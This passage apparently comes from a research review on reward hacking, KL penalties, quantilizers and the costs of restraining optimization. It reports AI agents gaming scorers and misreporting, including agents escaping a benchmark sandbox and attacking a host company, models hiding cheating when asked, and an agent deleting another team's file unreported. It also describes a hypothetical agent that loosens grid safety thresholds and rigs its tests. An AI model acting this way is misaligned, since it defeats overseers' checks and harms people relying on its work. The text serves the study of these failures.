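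Zhang and colleagues tested the penalties by training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on artificially heavy-tailed scores. They raised each score to a power of up to 10 while keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking but exaggerates the extremes. With a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's score rose and then collapsed. With orders from 2 to 10, it usually rose and leveled off. (Best-of-n depends only on the ranking, so this change to the scores would have had no effect on it.)

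In the second experiment, the heavy tail came from the attack itself. The policy learned to produce token sequences, often nonsensical as text, that an 8-billion-parameter reward model overrated. The independent score again rose and then fell with a KL penalty but leveled off with orders 2 and 4. This comparison somewhat favors the higher orders because all runs used the same penalty coefficient. For any given policy, a higher order gives a divergence at least as large, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty.

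### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. Starling's distribution on random tokens was ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor stand-in for a reference policy.

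Because samples seldom reach the extremes, the paper also reports an adversarial search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's responses. But the chat model would almost never write it, since its log probability was about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 points. (The paper prints 0.026, but 1% of the difference in scores is 0.019.) At the same distance, a policy could always give a response that Starling ranks in the top 1 in 600,000 of the chat model's responses.

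This is good evidence that the theorem's policies were not a practical threat with these models and this search, but weaker evidence about reward models in general. The two models are small by 2026 standards, the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and the errors might not be light-tailed even if the scores are.

Tail measurements are also easy to get wrong. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) estimated the tails of toxicity scores for text from four language models. The usual measure is a tail index, which is above zero for power-law tails. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. All four models first appeared to have very heavy tails, with indices of 0.9 to 1.2, because the estimates were fitted to probabilities, which can't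 exceed 1. After Zhou converted the probabilities to an unbounded scale, the indices were between −0.18 and 0. Even an index of zero doesn't rule out a heavy tail in Kwa and colleagues' sense, because log-normal distributions have both.

The term "heavy tail" can also mean different things. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) drew 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts and found reward tails that ranged from light to heavy. But the rewards are bounded, and a heavy tail in this paper means that many responses score close to the maximum. The result shows that reward tails differ a lot between prompts, but not that any prompt has the unbounded errors that make a KL penalty fail.

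Which responses fall in the tail of the score distribution may matter more than the distribution as a whole. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that best-of-n can keep improving even when scores are heavy-tailed, as long as correct responses dominate the tail.

Gui and colleagues tested this more directly on tasks where a program can check whether an answer is correct. In public data with 32 responses per prompt from four models on five tasks, failures among the top-scoring responses were rare and occurred only in code generation. Choosing the best of 32 is mild pressure, at most 2.5 nats. In a separate test with 256 responses per prompt, none of the reward models showed a clear decline when they were given both the question and the answer. When one of them was given only the answers to a set of math problems, its accuracy peaked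 at 4 responses per prompt and then fell by 6 percentage points.

All these measurements concern single pieces of text. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests that heavy tails are much more likely when rewards depend on outcomes in open-ended, real-world environments. An agent's profits, for example, can vary far more than the score of one chatbot answer.

### When the reference policy is only an imitation

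Even a limit that works under heavy tails only keeps a policy close to its reference, which for a language model usually began as an imitation of human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that staying close to an imitator doesn't keep a policy close to the people being imitated.

One reason is that KL divergence depends on direction. Training an imitator ensures that it gives reasonable probability to what people do, but hardly penalizes it for giving a little probability to things they never do. Suppose people never take some action, and the imitator takes it 0.5% of the time. The imitator is still an excellent model of people, with a divergence of only 0.005 nats in the direction training minimizes. A policy that always takes this action is 5.3 nats from the imitator but infinitely far from people.

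Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitator has this problem. Their imitator assigns a weight to every hypothesis about human behavior that a computer program could express, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and updates the weights on the data by Bayes' rule. For any hypothesis that fits the data and any event that has never happened, there is a second hypothesis that predicts the same behavior until that event, then a switch to a plan with a nearly maximal proxy score. Until the event happens, both hypotheses fit the data equally well, so their relative weights don't change. If the event and the plan take b extra bits to describe, the second hypothesis keeps about $2^{-b}$ times the weight of the first.

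A policy that waits for the event and then switches therefore has a KL divergence of at most about 0.69b nats from the imitator. For b = 20, the total is at most about 14 nats, whether the policy follows the plan for an hour or for years. Most of the divergence comes from the switch, because afterward the imitator assigns high probability to more of the same behavior.

More data hardly helps. As the data grows, the simplest event that is still unprecedented becomes more complex to describe, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

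Changing the measure of distance might make things worse. A limit of 0.05 on total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any set of outcomes) would allow a 5% chance of an action people never take, even if the imitation were perfect.

Nobody can run the ideal imitator, and the theorem shows only that a high-scoring policy exists nearby, not that training will find it. That policy is dangerous only if the behavior that earns a nearly maximal proxy score is bad.

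### The silent teacher

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used the language model Mixtral as the reference policy. They trained an agent to write the teacher's part in a conversation, while the original Mixtral wrote the student's. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1. Instead of the usual penalty, they enforced a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

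The agents, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages. The student tended to send an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. An agent used most of its budget on the first few empty messages. After those, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing used very little more. With a budget of 20 nats, agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation.

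An automated judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, preferred the original Mixtral's teaching to the 10-nat agents' in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agents' in 89%. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, silence was about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to limit the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

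A policy within 10 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy can always do what the reference does in about one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 teachers in real conversations would repeatedly meet a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from the human data than from the imitator, but this is a guess about the data. The experiment also doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing plans are simple, since silence would be simple with or without this reward. It does show that a policy can move a language model into a repetitive pattern with little KL divergence.

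### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference, an imitator that keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three hypotheses put an action at 20%, 5% and 0%, the imitator never takes it. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

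As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy within a KL limit of the imitator is therefore within the same limit of the demonstrator. The imitator's requests for help become rare over time, but nobody knows how to build a practical version of it. An ensemble of models is the obvious approximation, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where catastrophe is possible, because the models can share blind spots.

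In a forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan stops working once people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that if designers can extend a reward to new situations, they can probably extend a notion of normal behavior too, though normal behavior isn't necessarily safe. The first reader thought rewards extend further than notions of normal behavior, since people can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria without understanding every step. Another suggestion was to check whether behavior looks normal at several scales, including token by token and in a summary, because a summary would probably have exposed the silent teacher.

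### References that already misbehave

An AI system that perfectly imitates known behavior is no safer than that behavior. One commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers unsafe training data a more important problem than the statistical trade-off between selection and safety.

Distance limits offer little protection against behavior that is already common. The reference policies that invented details about nonexistent things in 83% and 95% of cases would have to move only 0.19 and 0.05 nats to do so every time. A quantilizer's cap is also loose. With q = 10%, a flaw found in 5% of reference responses can appear in half of the selected ones.

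Selection amplifies a flaw only if the evaluator favors it, but a penalty on drift from the reference policy limits how much training can reduce a flaw the evaluator disfavors. Suppose the reference policy invents details 83% of the time, and an honest answer scores one point more than an invented one. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the best policy still invents details 64% of the time.

### Measurements that would settle the two questions

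To find out whether rare errors are large enough to matter, researchers need to know the true quality of the highest-scoring responses. Gui and colleagues propose taking the average true reward of the top-scoring few percent and subtracting the average for all responses. A negative result means hard selection does worse than picking a response at random. They used half their data to choose a limit on n and the other half to test it. The measure predicted where a limit would help, but only about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did.

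The measurement must extend as far into the tail as the optimization will. A budget of 8 nats corresponds to the top 1 in 3,000 responses, so researchers would need several thousand responses per prompt and reliable judgments of the best few. They should also check whether the evaluator's errors vary more among bad responses. For agents, they would need to do the same with thousands of complete tasks, including the outcomes.

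Researchers can test an imitator by comparing how often it and its demonstrators do the things that optimization amplifies, especially in situations missing from the training data. In the silent teacher example, anyone with access to Mixtral's training data could count the conversations in which a teacher repeatedly says nothing. A rate below 1 in 22,000 would support Cohen and colleagues' guess.

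Designers can also sample the reference policy and look for harmful behavior directly. If they find none in n independent samples, they can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. To keep harm below 0.1% with a 10% quantilizer, they would need about 30,000 clean samples. If a policy can move up to 10 nats from the reference, they would need about 66,000 to rule out every harmful behavior it could produce every time. At 20 nats, they would need about 1.5 billion. The samples would also have to come from the situations the policy will face, including ones that haven't happened yet.

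## Is restraint worth its cost, in current and in stronger systems?

A limit can keep a policy where its score is reliable and still not be worth using, because it also rules out good behavior that the reference policy seldom produces. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) judge that weakening optimization uniformly would reduce performance too much to be a good safety measure. Their paper sets out Google DeepMind's safety plan, which relies mainly on better oversight during training, and on monitoring and access controls in case a model is misaligned anyway.

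This is a judgment about the drawbacks of *uniform* restraint, not a measurement of them. Several of the same researchers developed MONA, a more selective method that ignores later rewards but doesn't limit the search within each step.

### The price of a limit

Restraint is hardest to justify when the evaluator is almost never wrong. Suppose a program checks every proof, and the reference policy proves a certain theorem once in a million tries. A 10% quantilizer would prove it at most once in 100,000 tries. A policy limited to 2 nats of KL divergence could succeed about 18% of the time, but always succeeding would take 13.8 nats. Because the checker's scores are reliable even for the highest-scoring outputs, the limits give up most of the value and prevent no errors.

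When the evaluator is flawed, the right amount of restraint can raise true value. Using the curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted to their 2022 experiments, we can roughly estimate how much gain is lost with too much or too little restraint. Let x be the distance a policy has moved (the square root of its KL divergence) divided by the distance at which the gold score peaks. The gain as a share of the peak gain is then x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − ln x) for reinforcement learning.

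| KL divergence, as a multiple of its value at the peak | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 19% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 9 | −300% | −30% |

Stopping at a quarter of the best divergence loses 15% to 25% of the gain, while going to four times the best divergence loses 39% to 100%. On these curves, too much restraint loses less than too little, unless the limit is extremely tight. The last row probably extrapolates the fits too far, and designers don't know where the peak is. In the small tasks that Karwowski and colleagues studied, a rule cautious enough to prevent every drop lost 10% to 44% of the true reward on average.

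Any fixed limit on optimization forgoes more gain as the evaluator improves. If the coefficient for eroding gains in the best-of-n curve falls by half, the peak moves to four times the KL divergence, and a limit at the old peak forgoes a quarter of the gain available at the new one. So DeepMind's judgment and the reply to it can both be right, for different evaluators.

### Do trained networks maximize their reward?

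Restraint would be less necessary if trained systems were not really maximizers. Turner, who also co-wrote the DeepMind paper, made this objection in the 2022 post *Reward is not the optimization target*. Training with reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, but the finished network doesn't necessarily represent the reward or try to get more of it.

In Turner's example, a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The network is processing trash, cans and arm movements when the reward arrives, so training strengthens its responses to those things. The robot may later learn what the button does, but it has no particular reason to seize the button, because training never strengthened a tendency to pursue it.

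The mathematics of training supports part of this. In the simplest case, a policy has one adjustable parameter for each response, and an average training step changes the parameter for response y in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(R(y)-\bar R\big)$$

where $\bar R$ is the policy's average score. Suppose the average is 1, and a hack that scores 10 turns up once in 10 million responses. The push toward it is 0.0000009. A common response, with a probability of 10% and a score only half a point above average, gets a push of 0.05, which is about 55,000 times as strong. If training grades 300,000 responses, there is a 3% chance that the hack appears even once. An exact maximizer would choose it every time.

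Arguments about exact maxima, such as those for corners of polytopes and edge instantiation, may therefore apply poorly to trained networks. The statistical arguments apply better, since they only require selection that favors high scores. In the 2022 experiments, the gold score fell after a moderate amount of training, and the explanation does not require the policy to have a high score as its goal.

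Some procedures around the network do maximize. Best-of-n with 10 million draws has a 63% chance of drawing the hack, and if it does, it always returns the hack, regardless of the network's goals. An agent that writes many plans and keeps the top-rated one selects in the same way, and so does a developer who trains many versions of a model and releases the one with the best benchmark results.

Some agents also seem to pursue scores directly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from their isolated test environment during ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. This is consistent with Turner's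 argument, which is only that reward doesn't *automatically* become a network's goal. But developers can't count on training to produce agents that are indifferent to their scores.

### How often current models cheat

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios come from 11 environments, and each model repeats every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

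| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. But the large differences are hard to dismiss, and they exist even between models from the same company. Some of the strongest public models are among those that cheat least, so a low rate doesn't seem to require a weak model. We can't tell from the rates how developers achieved this or what performance they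 gave up for it.

In other tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five frontier models cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most of them would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). UK AISI counts a run as cheating if the model leaves the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. It uses a language model to search the records for such actions, which may miss some, so it treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

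The wording of a rule can greatly change how often a model cheats. Minh Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure its ability to play chess. It used a chess engine in all 20 games, won 19, drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final answer. When Minh Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model can work out by its own reasoning, it used the engine in none of five games and lost them all. Five games is a small sample, and a model that cheats 45% of the time would still show no cheating in 5% of such tests, but the contrast with 20 out of 20 is clear. At least some measured cheating may come from unclear instructions, which restraint during training would not fix.

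### Cheating that spreads without training

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on how agents influence one another. The experiments used programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told agents not to special-case or bypass tests, and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

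Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. The difference came from an added sentence telling agents that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record but not the sentence.

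When agents saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% of them cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Early warnings worked better. With one cheater and no label on the submissions, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One chat message from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two messages reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

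Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbors' work, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rule. In a separate experiment within one conversation, however, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted later cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not.

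The models' weights never changed throughout. In a fixed situation, a penalty on drift would register a rise in cheating from 4% to 94% as a move of 2.8 nats. Here the penalty would be zero, because the policy was the same and only its situation differed.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. Vaid tested only programming tasks with a single faulty test and planted the first cheat in most experiments.

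### Where the cheating lies

All these rates show agents exploiting evaluators, but they don't show that the behavior lay outside the range where the evaluators were reliable. Vaid's faulty test, for example, was unreliable even on familiar behavior. It rejected every correct program, including the most ordinary ones, so staying close to familiar behavior would not have corrected it.

To find out where cheating happens, researchers would need to know which behavior the developers used to build and check each evaluator, and how likely the reference policy was to produce each graded run. They would also need an independent verdict on whether each run did what the designers wanted. They could then compare the evaluator's error rates on well-covered and poorly covered runs, much as Dai and colleagues did for a reward model's training data. If errors were rare on well-covered runs and common on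 poorly covered ones, this would support the idea that cheating happens past the edge of the trusted region. Similar error rates on both would suggest a bad evaluator instead.

The independent verdict is often the hardest part, because human inspectors and language-model judges both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable hacks in realistic coding tasks so that a program can reliably identify when an agent uses one. It also tests whether prompts prevent exploits they don't mention.

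A different experiment would measure how much restraint reduces a model's performance. Developers could train the same model with several strengths of penalty, then report how often each version completes its tasks honestly and how often it cheats. Comparisons between finished products can't separate the effect of restraint from the effects of their other differences.

### When a fixed objective becomes dangerous

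Most known reward hacking has done little harm. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues ask what happens when the agent is far more capable. In their model, designers assign each possible outcome a true reward between −1 and 1, but they give the agent a proxy reward. The agent then learns everything about its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score. That score depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

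They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below some threshold between the outcomes of two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen objective might rearrange the world into something people wouldn't recognize.

The main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

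$$\text{information}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\varepsilon)\big)$$

Here Bern(x) is a coin that lands heads with probability x, V† is the safety threshold, and ε is the average value from the best random objective plus half a standard deviation. Each outcome has an average probability, across possible environments, that a fully informed agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these averages.

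If V† is 0.5 and ε is 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy must contain at least 4 billion bits. A comparison between two responses provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 billion comparisons, about 13,000 times the number in the largest dataset in Aouad and colleagues' experiments.

The factor 1/p appears because the designers don't know which outcomes will be possible. In a simplified version of the proof, every outcome has one of 1/p labels, and only outcomes with one of those labels are possible. The designers choose the proxy before knowing which label that is, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome highest within nearly every label. This takes a few bits per label, and there are a billion labels.

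Random behavior is safe in this setting because causing a disaster takes skill. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid, with a proxy that counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. An agent that made random edits would get almost none of them accepted. A very capable agent might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, loosen the safety thresholds that trigger them, and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. There would then be fewer outages until a catastrophic blackout. As with Yudkowsky's cauldron, forbidding this plan would leave other harmful plans available.

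### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem treats the true reward of each outcome as an independent draw, so learning that one outcome is good provides no information about any other, which isn't how real preferences work. A second theorem groups outcomes that have the same reward, and p is then the chance of reaching the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p stays tiny, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible.

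A broad group might break that assumption. Suppose "the grid works and nobody is hurt" were one group with a uniformly good reward. A capable agent could reach some outcome in it in almost any environment, so p would be close to 1 and the bound would drop from 4 billion bits to about 4. One could reply that no short description picks out only good outcomes, since the grid could work while something else people value is lost. The theorem doesn't resolve this disagreement over whether human values are too complex to write down, which also arises with edge instantiation.

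The theorem also assumes that an agent can learn nothing about which outcomes are good from which ones are attainable. But people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves, so an agent could learn something about their preferences by looking at it.

It matters at least as much that the proxy is set in advance. Marklund and colleagues point out that designers could correct an agent as they watch it act, and that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave open when such updating would prevent catastrophe, and what happens with systems like today's, which developers train for a limited time and then deploy with frozen weights. Turner's objection applies to these systems because the theorem describes an exact maximizer, and a frozen network may not behave like one.

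### Limiting capability by the right amount

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The starting point is a random choice among the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. A restrained agent maximizes λ times the expected proxy minus the KL divergence from that starting point, so a larger λ means more optimization pressure. If some of the starting policies really are better than others, then however tightly we limit the information a proxy can contain, some proxy within that limit beats the starting point when optimized with some λ above zero.

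Under a KL penalty, the best choice reweights each policy in proportion to exp(λ × its expected proxy score). As λ increases from 0, the average true value initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true value across the starting policies. Even a poor proxy therefore helps at first, as long as this covariance is positive.

To see how the benefit can disappear, suppose half of the starting policies do nothing, with a proxy score and true value of 0. Nearly all the rest do useful work, with a score and value of 1. One in a million causes a disaster, with a score of 3 and a true value of −100.

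| λ | Chance of disaster | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 in 93,000 | 0.73 |
| 2.5 | 1 in 3,600 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1 in 24 | −3.2 |
| 10 | 99.9% | −99.9 |

Moderate pressure nearly doubles the value, but twice that pressure is worse than doing nothing. The theorem proves that some helpful λ exists but doesn't show how to find it, and the gain may be tiny. Improving on the starting point also means little, since an untrained network is useless. Developers today start from pretrained language models, which already contain a lot of information about people and the world, so the argument that ignorant behavior is harmless doesn't apply to them.

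Marklund and colleagues accept that limiting a system's capability also limits its value, and they call for methods that reduce the risk without this loss. Shah and colleagues hope to manage the risk by testing as they go. They assume that capabilities won't jump suddenly as developers add computing power and research effort, and their plan isn't meant to cover arbitrarily capable systems. In the example, raising λ from 2.5 to 3.5 would increase the disaster rate from 1 in 3,600 to 1 in 470, so 10,000 tests at each step would give designers warning. This works only if they can run the tests without causing real disasters and the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use.
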